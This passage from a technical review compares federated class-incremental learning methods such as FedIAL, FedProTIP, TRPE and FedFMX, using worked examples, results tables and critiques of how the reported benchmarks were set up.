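Dopico-Castro, Fontenla-Romero and colleagues (2026), in *Partition-Invariant Federated Class-Incremental Learning via Closed-Form Aggregation of Sufficient Statistics*, take a different approach to the formula. Their method, FedIAL, keeps the backbone frozen from the start and solves a separate regression for each class. Examples of a class get one weight in that class's regression and all other examples get another. Each class $c$ therefore has its own version of $G$,

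$$G^{(c)} = \sum_i \omega_{i,c}^2\, x_i x_i^\top,$$

where $x_i$ is the feature vector with a constant 1 added and $\omega_{i,c}$ is the weight.

They prove that the resulting classifier doesn't depend on how the data are split among clients. Client $i$ puts its weighted feature vectors side by side in a matrix $H_i$ and sends its main directions $U_i$ and their strengths $S_i$, which satisfy

$$H_i H_i^\top = U_i S_i^2 U_i^\top$$

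The server places the matrices $U_i S_i$ of all clients side by side. Multiplying the combined matrix by its transpose gives the sum of the terms $U_i S_i^2 U_i^\top$, which equals the $G^{(c)}$ computed from the pooled data. The equivalent of $M$ is a plain sum over clients. The results do not depend on the order of the clients or the route their statistics take to the server.

The proof assumes that arithmetic is exact and that clients drop no directions, and it covers only the data that clients supply. In the main experiments, 10 of 30 clients took part in each task, so that task's statistics did not include the other 20 clients' images.

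A new class starts with an empty $G^{(c)}$. When COVID-19 appears, the output for pneumonia keeps its statistics and adds the COVID-19 patients as negative examples. The output for COVID-19 learns only from current patients, none of whom has pneumonia, so it can give high scores to pneumonia patients.

The four points show the effect without the weights and the added constant. If the vector for D comes from task 2's matrix alone, it is (−1/3, 0) instead of (−0.24, −0.05). The point of class A then scores 0.33 on D, up from 0.19. It is still classified as A, which scores 0.45, but the margin has shrunk by more than half.

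Dopico-Castro and colleagues attribute the problem to missing data and call it independent of how one computes the classifier. Their own formulas suggest otherwise. Every old example is a negative example for a new class, so all of them have the same weight $\omega_-$ in its regression. The old data's share of $G^{(c)}$ is therefore

$$\omega_-^2 \sum_{i\ \text{old}} x_i x_i^\top,$$

a constant times the unweighted matrix that STSA and AFCL keep. The first column of that matrix is the sum of all old feature vectors, thanks to the added constant, and this sum gives the old data's share of the class's column in $M$. If the server also kept this one matrix, it could give each new class complete evidence about the old ones. The gap comes from storing statistics only per class, and it doesn't arise with a shared $G$.

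FedIAL replays stored feature vectors of old classes, up to 500 per client. A vector takes about 2 KB, compared with 150 KB for an image. Before each update, the clients report how many images of each new class and how many stored vectors of each old class they have. The server then sets quotas so that every old class counts as much as the largest new one. For example, if the largest new class has 500 images, and clients North and South have 30 and 10 stored vectors of an old class, North repeats its vectors until they count as 375 examples and South until they count as 125.

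Their main tests used ten tasks, a ResNet-18 pretrained on photographs from Flickr and Instagram, and clients that each held a random 60% of a task's classes:

| | CIFAR-100, final accuracy (%) | Tiny ImageNet, final accuracy (%) | Energy on CIFAR-100 (Wh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning without Forgetting, federated | 37.9 | 31.1 | 272 |
| TARGET | 5.2 | 34.2 | 1,936 |
| LANDER | 28.7 | 11.9 | 2,152 |
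| STSA | 52.0 | 39.4 | 95 |
| FedIAL | 57.5 | 53.3 | 125 |
| *FedIAL without shared quotas* | 24.2 | 21.1 | |
| *Gradient-trained head on the same features* | 48.7 | 45.8 | |

The large gaps to the gradient-based methods should be interpreted with some caution. TARGET scored 5.2% on CIFAR-100, far below the 24.8% that its developers reported for ten tasks, so its settings probably didn't suit this test. The last row is a fairer comparison because that head used the same frozen features and differed in how the clients trained it. It lost 8.8 points on CIFAR-100, which Dopico-Castro and colleagues attribute to client drift.

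Across four levels of skew, from an even split to a strongly uneven one, FedIAL stayed between 57.4% and 57.9%. The small differences come from the random choice of stored vectors. STSA ranged from 50.4% to 55.3%, probably because skew affects its training on the first task.

The quotas are essential, since accuracy fell to 24.2% when each client balanced its stored vectors on its own. But AFCL, which has a shared $G$ and no replay, reached 58.6% on CIFAR-100 and 54.7% on Tiny ImageNet, slightly more than FedIAL. This doesn't prove that AFCL is better, because the two experiments differ in their clients and perhaps in the pretraining of their ResNet-18. But it supports the conclusion that replay fixes a problem specific to FedIAL's formulation.

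### What the backbone has already seen

The exactness proofs compare a federated classifier with a centralised one *on the same features*. They don't promise that either is good. Guan and colleagues' results on CIFAR-100 with moderate skew make the difference clear:

| Final accuracy (%) | STSA | Best competing method | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, trained from scratch on task 1 | 35.0 | 33.1 | 76.7 |
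| Vision transformer, pretrained on ImageNet-21K | 89.7 | 76.8 | 92.5 |

In both rows, STSA computes the same classifier that pooled data would give for its features. The backbone in the first row learned from only ten classes, and the result is 42 points below joint training. In the second row, the gap is less than three points. With 50 classes in the first task, STSA from scratch rose to 59.4%, against 46.2% for LANDER. With milder skew and ten classes in the first task, LANDER led by 37.5% to 35.1%.

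Most of the good results therefore depend on pretraining, which has often covered the classes that the benchmark presents as new. ImageNet-R is the clearest case, because its images are renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. FedIAL's experiment on ImageNet-R used a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K and then fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K, whose 1,000 classes include all 200. The backbone had already learned to distinguish these classes using labelled photographs before the first task began.

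The overlap is harder to measure for CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. Dopico-Castro and colleagues state that their ResNet-18 was pretrained on photo collections separate from the benchmarks. But separate images can still show the same things, and a billion Instagram photographs almost certainly include the animals, vehicles and furniture of CIFAR-100. These benchmarks mostly measure how well a method attaches labels to familiar categories as they arrive. A federation learning to recognize COVID-19 in early 2020 would not have had this help, because no pretraining data could have contained the disease.

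ImageNet-R is still a fair test of a change in style. In FedIAL's version, with ten tasks, the vision transformer gave these results:

| | Final accuracy (%) | Energy (Wh) |
|---|---|---|
| STSA | 62.97 | 401 |
| FedIAL, backbone fully frozen | 66.04 | 504 |
| FedIAL, adapters trained in the first task only | 72.00 | 588 |
| FedIAL, adapters trained in every task | 72.20 | 2,400 |

The *adapters* are small modules beside the layers of the frozen network, and the clients train them by federated averaging. Training them once added six points. Training them throughout added only 0.2 points more and used four times the energy. Adapting once to a new style was enough here, perhaps because all ten tasks share the same mixture of styles and the network already knew the objects. The experiment doesn't cover cases such as a new kind of scan, which would change both the style and the categories.

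The change hurts weaker backbones more. AFCL's ResNet-18 reached 38.2% on ImageNet-R. Dopico-Castro and colleagues say that medical imaging may lack suitable pretrained features. FedRAN's 88.2% on VTAB is more encouraging because that benchmark includes medical images, but Arockiaraj and colleagues report only one figure for all its domains, so accuracy on the medical images could be much lower.

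### When the features have to change

If the backbone changes after a task, the old statistics no longer match the features it produces. Suppose training on task 2 makes the backbone swap the two coordinates of every point. An image of class A now has the features (1, −1), but the sums from task 1 still contain (−1, 1). Adding the statistics from task 2 to the old ones gives a classifier that scores this image 0.19 on D and −0.45 on A. The addition is still exact, but the server can't recompute the old sums because the old images are gone.

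These statistics are harder to correct than a stored class mean, which PRO-MAX updates by measuring how the features of similar new images shift. The same estimate could update $M$, because each column is a class mean times the number of examples in that class. But $G$ also depends on how the product of every pair of features changes, which an average shift doesn't determine.

STSA and FedIAL avoid the problem by learning features only during the first task. This makes the first task unusually important, but more training on it isn't always better. In FedIAL's tests on Tiny ImageNet, STSA scored 39.4% with ten tasks and 48.3% with 40. The difference most likely comes from the first task, since later tasks only add to the sums. The first task had 20 classes in the ten-task test and five in the 40-task test. Training a well-pretrained network on 20 classes may have damaged general features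 that the other 180 needed. But when STSA trained from scratch, a larger first task helped a great deal.

*DeepAFL* (2026) extends the closed-form approach to the features themselves. It learns several layers without gradients and remains insensitive to how the data are spread among clients, but it only handles data that are all available at once. The paper leaves continual learning to future work because updating the layers in a later phase may invalidate the features from an earlier one, as the swapped coordinates illustrate.

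## Inferring the hidden task from the input

STSA and FedIAL freeze the features so that old statistics stay valid. A federation can instead let the network keep learning, keep something separate for each task, and predict which task each test image belongs to. Once the model has predicted the task, it only has to distinguish that task's classes, which reduces class-incremental learning to task-incremental learning. Kim and colleagues' decomposition implies that this works only if both task-ID prediction and within-task prediction are good.

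Suppose a model picks the right task for a share $r$ of the test images. Among those images it gives the right class for a share $a$, and among the others for a share $b$. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = r\,a + (1-r)\,b$$

When each task has its own head, overall accuracy is $ra + (1 - r)b$, where $r$ is the fraction of inputs whose task is inferred correctly, $a$ is the accuracy with the right head, and $b$ is the accuracy with a wrong one. If the tasks have disjoint label sets, $b$ is zero, because a wrong task's head has no output for the right class. With $r = 0.8$ and $a = 0.9$, accuracy is 72%, and even perfect heads couldn't raise it above 80%. If all tasks share one label set, a wrong task's head can still predict the right class. With $b = 0.5$ and the same $r$ and $a$, accuracy would be 82%.

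### When no client has seen the whole task

A single learner can train a detector on all of a task's classes, but a client often holds only some of them. In the earlier example, task 2 consists of influenza and COVID-19, and North has only COVID-19 patients. A detector that North trains alone gives low scores to everything that doesn't look like COVID-19, including influenza. Suppose this detector gives an influenza scan a score of 0.1, while North's detector for task 1 (pneumonia and tuberculosis) gives it 0.3 because influenza can look like pneumonia. North then chooses task 1, which doesn't include influenza, so it can't classify the scan correctly.

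Averaging the scores of several hospitals doesn't reliably help. If South, which has treated influenza, gives the scan 0.9 for task 2 and 0.1 for task 1, the two hospitals' averages are 0.5 for task 2 and 0.2 for task 1, so task 2 scores higher. With eight more hospitals like North, the averages become 0.18 for task 2 and 0.28 for task 1, so task 1 scores higher. Combining the hospitals' knowledge of a task before scoring any image is safer.

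### FedProTIP: a set of directions for each task

FedProTIP, which Cha and colleagues introduced in September 2025, describes a task by the main directions of its features and pools these directions across clients:

1. While learning a new task, each client removes from every gradient $g$ the part that lies along the directions of earlier tasks. If these directions are the columns of a matrix $\Phi$, the client uses $g - \Phi\Phi^\top g$ instead of $g$.
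2. At the end of the task, each client runs some of its images through the finished global model and records the inputs to each layer. It subtracts the part that the old directions already cover, finds the main directions of the rest, and keeps the fewest that make up 70% of the total strength. If the strengths are 6, 3 and 1, it keeps two.
3. The clients send these directions to the server. The server goes through them client by client and adds whatever its collection for the task doesn't yet cover.
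4. Each client measures how strongly the last-layer features of its own images overlap with each task's directions. If $U_t$ holds the directions of task $t$ and $h$ is a feature vector, the overlap is $\lVert U_t U_t^\top h \rVert$. With $T$ tasks, this gives $T$ numbers for each task that the client has learned, which serve as the task's *reference vector*.
5. For a test image, the model computes the same $T$ numbers. The server compares them with every client's reference vectors by cosine similarity, which depends on the proportions of the numbers and not on their size. Each client's references produce one vote for a task, and the majority decides which head classifies the image.

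Suppose the last layer receives two features, and task 1 has only the direction (1, 0). Images of task 2 typically have the features (1.5, 1.5). Task 1 already covers the first feature, so task 2 adds only the direction (0, 1). Without the projection, a gradient step on such an image would change a weight vector by some multiple $c$ of (1.5, 1.5), which would change the score of an old image with features (2, 0.2) by $3.3c$. With the projection, the step is $c$ times (0, 1.5), and the score changes by only $0.3c$.

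At test time, the reference vectors are (2, 0.2) for task 1 and (1.5, 1.5) for task 2. A new image with features (1, 0.8) has a similarity of 0.84 to the first and 0.99 to the second, so the model chooses task 2. Choosing the task with the largest overlap would have given task 1, because 1 is greater than 0.8. The pattern of overlaps is better for identifying the task than the largest overlap alone, because later tasks reuse many of the directions used by earlier tasks.

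FOT also protects old directions, but the server applies the projection only after averaging. During local training, each client's model can drift along the old directions, and the client computes its later gradients from the drifted model. When the server removes the drift, the remaining update still suits the drifted model. In tests with increasingly strong label skew, projecting during local training always beat projecting on the server.

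Pooling the directions in step 3 addresses missing classes. If North's COVID-19 scans contribute one direction and South's influenza scans another, the pooled directions for task 2 cover both diseases, and an influenza scan overlaps strongly with them at every hospital. The vote in step 5 is less reliable because North's reference vector for task 2 describes only COVID-19. If most hospitals have never treated influenza, their votes could outweigh South's. The experiments don't test this, since Cha and colleagues gave every client at least one image of every class in each task.

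The server receives the directions separately from each hospital, so they also reveal something about each client's patients. In a more private version, each client multiplies its directions by a random matrix, and secure aggregation lets the server see only the sum. With 128 random columns, this version reached 85.6% accuracy on CIFAR-100 and sent 16.1 MB per client and task. With 64 columns, accuracy fell to 75.4%. FOT sends 48 MB, and the default version of FedProTIP sends 9.8 MB after the first task and 0.3 MB after the tenth.

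### How often the predicted task is right

The main experiments used five clients with moderate label skew and a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. The last column gives the share of correct task predictions after the last task:

| | Identity given (%) | Identity hidden, one head (%) | Task predicted (%) | Correct task predictions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | 86.3 | 48.4 | 86.0 | 99.6 |
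| ImageNet-R, 10 tasks | 61.7 | 35.6 | 54.5 | 87.4 |
| DomainNet, 6 styles | 28.8 | 28.9 | 25.3 | 87.7 |

In the first two rows, the three accuracies come from the same trained networks and differ only in the test, so they directly measure the effect of task prediction. They also fit the formula above with $b = 0$. On ImageNet-R, for example, 0.874 × 61.7% gives 53.9%, close to the measured 54.5%.

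All styles in DomainNet share the same 345 classes, so FedProTIP can infer the wrong style and still predict the right class. This seems to have happened very rarely. Multiplying the rate of correct style prediction (0.877) by the accuracy when the style is known (28.8%) gives 25.2%, almost exactly the measured accuracy. The estimate is rough, because accuracy varied by more than a point between runs. The reason may be that FedProTIP gives each style its own head, and a head trained on quick line drawings is of little use for photographs. A single head for all styles was 3.6 points more accurate, so it can be better not to infer the task when tasks share their labels.

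The CIFAR-100 result is surprisingly good. Cha and colleagues describe the prediction as working on one test image, but two of their results suggest that it used groups of images from the same task. First, the accuracy gap between predicted and given task identity shrank as the batch size grew, from 3.6 points with 32 images to 0.3 with 64 and zero with 128. They attribute this to noisier features in small batches. Second, a pretrained vision transformer reached 98.4% among all 100 classes, while joint training of a similar network reached only 92.5% in Guan and colleagues' experiments.

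If the test images did arrive in groups, the grouping provided information about the task. Suppose a method can pick the right one of two tasks from a single image only 60% of the time. A majority vote over 65 images from the same task would then be right about 95% of the time. A hospital that diagnoses patients one at a time has no such groups, and sorting its scans into them would require already knowing the task. So the 86.0% is probably not comparable with results from methods that classify each image separately, such as FOT's 41.8%. FedProTIP's 48.4% with one head is a fairer comparison, and it is still higher than FOT's.

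### Prompts, embeddings and experts

Other methods use information about the task without restricting the possible answers. TRPE, the prompt method of Dong and colleagues, chooses a task's prompt by comparing the image's features with the tasks' keys. Each client trains a task's key to resemble the features of its images, and the server averages the clients' keys. A wrong prompt distorts the features, but the right class is still available because the head covers the classes of all tasks, so $b$ can be above zero even with disjoint label sets.

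Averaging the keys also brings in classes that a client lacks, but the average key can match each class less closely. If North's COVID-19 scans have the features (1, 0) and South's influenza scans have (0, 1), the average key is (0.5, 0.5). Its similarity to an influenza scan is 0.71, whereas North's own key would have a similarity of zero. But if another task has the key (0.3, 0.95), that key's similarity to the influenza scan is 0.95, so the model picks the wrong prompt.

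TRPE also shares knowledge between tasks. If a new task is closely related to an old one, its prompt starts from the old task's prompt instead of from random numbers. The proxy server estimates how related the tasks are from the gradients of the old prompts on the new data. On CIFAR-100 with ten tasks, TRPE reached 87.6%, compared with 82.8% for HiDe-Prompt, a single-learner prompt method combined with federated training. With 20 tasks, TRPE reached 84.3% and HiDe-Prompt 80.4%. Clients received data from only 40% of each task's classes in these experiments, so the setup is closer than FedProTIP's to the case where clients lack classes.

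In *Task-Aware Prompt Gradient Projection for Parameter-Efficient Tuning Federated Class-Incremental Learning*, Ke, Shi and colleagues argue against separate prompts for each task, on the grounds that a growing pool of prompts takes up storage, may leak private information and does little to pass knowledge from one task to the next. Their method, TPPR, trains one set of prompts for all tasks, which has about 0.1 million parameters, compared with 11.5 million for a ResNet-18. The server generates synthetic images of old classes, and the clients project the gradients of the prompts in the deeper layers away from the directions that these images use. The model can't choose a wrong prompt because it has only one set, but it still has to compare the classes of all tasks.

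In FedGTEA, as Haolin Li and Hoda Bidkhori describe it, a small network turns each image into a vector, and the average over a batch is the *task embedding*. The head receives this embedding together with the image's features, so the embedding serves as a hint and the model never names a task. The server treats each task's embeddings as a normal distribution and trains the model to move the distributions apart. With a single dimension, the squared distance between two tasks is

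$$(\mu_1 - \mu_2)^2 + (\sigma_1 - \sigma_2)^2,$$

so means of 1 and 4 with standard deviations of 1 and 2 give 9 + 1 = 10. Each client also trains a generator of images, and the server estimates the distributions from the synthetic images of all clients. This covers classes that any one client lacks, as long as the generators reproduce them well.

On CIFAR-100 with ten tasks, FedGTEA reached 35.9%, compared with 33.1% for GLFC and 32.2% for a version without the embedding and the separation. The gain is small. Like FedProTIP's prediction, the embedding is unreliable when a batch mixes patients from several tasks, because the batch average then doesn't describe any one task.

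Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher-Routed Mixture of Experts for Federated Class-Incremental Learning*, don't tie the parts of their model to tasks. Their method, FedFMX, has a shared backbone and four *experts*, each a small network with its own head. During training, it estimates how much each expert could learn from an image and how much old knowledge the update might damage. The damage estimate uses the same importance numbers $F_i$ as EWC:

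$$\text{cost} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i F_i\, g_i^2,$$

where $g$ is the expert's gradient on the image, scaled to length one. If an expert has importances of 0.9 and 0.1 and the gradient is (1, 0), the cost is 0.45. For an expert with importances of 0.1 and 0.9 it is only 0.05, so the image would do less harm there.

This calculation needs the correct label, which isn't available at test time. A small network, the *gate*, therefore learns to predict the choices from the image's features alone, and at test time the model combines the two experts that the gate ranks highest. Clients don't need to agree on which task an image belongs to, so a class can't be treated as outside its task just because one client lacks it. The gate could still choose badly for images of a class that few clients have.

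On CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, with 100 clients, FedFMX reached 50.3% accuracy, compared with 46.3% for FedCBDR. FedFMX's accuracy fell to 46.0% when only one expert was trained per image, and to 48.5% when the number of experts was fixed. Training several experts per image and varying their number therefore added 4.3 points, about as much as FedFMX's 4.0-point lead over FedCBDR.

### Similar tasks, small tasks and different orders

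Similar tasks are hard to tell apart by their directions. FedProTIP's uploads shrink from 9.8 to 0.3 MB because later tasks add few new directions, so two late tasks can have nearly the same reference vectors. For example, (1.5, 1.5, 0) and (1.5, 1.4, 0.2) have a cosine similarity of 0.995, so a little noise in an image's features can change which task is inferred.

Cha and colleagues tested a related case by letting neighbouring CIFAR-100 tasks share classes. With one shared class, accuracy was 83.9% when the task was predicted and 84.0% when it was given. With two shared classes, accuracy with the predicted task fell to 77.0%, though part of that drop may come from the increase from 11 to 14 tasks. Cha and colleagues add that the method may fail if the same inputs occur in two tasks with different labels. A chest X-ray that shows two diseases could cause this problem.

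CUB-200, a set of photographs of 200 bird species, is a harder test for TRPE because every task consists of birds. With ten tasks, TRPE reached 83.9% accuracy and HiDe-Prompt 82.0%, a smaller lead than on CIFAR-100. TRPE's accuracy fell to 75.0% with a backbone pretrained without labels. General pretraining on labelled photographs probably helped the model tell birds apart before the first task began.

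FedGTEA's training objective doesn't guarantee that similar tasks move apart. It minimises one divided by the sum of the squared distances between all pairs of tasks. Three tasks with equal spreads and means of 0, 0 and 100 have a sum of 20,000, while means of 0, 5 and 10 give only 150. The objective therefore favours the first arrangement, even though two of its tasks are identical. An objective based on the distance between the closest pair would avoid this.

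Many small tasks are worse. The same 200 classes of ImageNet-R gave these results for FedProTIP when split into 5, 10 or 20 tasks:

| | 5 tasks | 10 tasks | 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct task predictions after the last task (%) | 88.5 | 87.4 | 40.6 |
| Accuracy with the predicted task (%) | 54.5 | 54.5 | 25.6 |
| Accuracy with one head for all classes (%) | 47.0 | 35.6 | 22.8 |

Dividing the second row by the first gives 62%, 62% and 63%, so the heads did about equally well in all three cases once the task was right. Worse task prediction therefore accounts for almost the whole drop. Cha and colleagues attribute the worse prediction to each task having fewer classes and images, which makes the tasks' directions less distinctive. Choosing a head by predicted task was still more accurate than using a single head, but by only 2.9 points with 20 tasks, compared with 18.8 points with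 ten.

These results don't show what happens when clients learn tasks in different orders. FedProTIP builds a task's directions when all clients finish the task together, and its DomainNet experiments tested two task orders, each shared by every client. Suppose South learns influenza and COVID-19 first and North learns them a step later. By then the server would have added the directions for both diseases to the protected set. North would have to remove from its gradients the directions that its COVID-19 scans need, so it could hardly improve the shared features for its own patients.

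TRPE doesn't need a timetable because each client detects a new task from a jump in entropy, but the jump doesn't show which task it is. If North starts learning COVID-19 in the same round as South starts learning lung cancer, the server would apparently treat both as one task and average their keys, and the average might match neither disease well. FedFMX should in principle handle this better, since its experts don't need shared task numbers. Yuan and colleagues want to solve the problem of clients encountering new classes at different times, among others, but their main experiments vary label skew and the number of tasks, not the order in which clients learn them.
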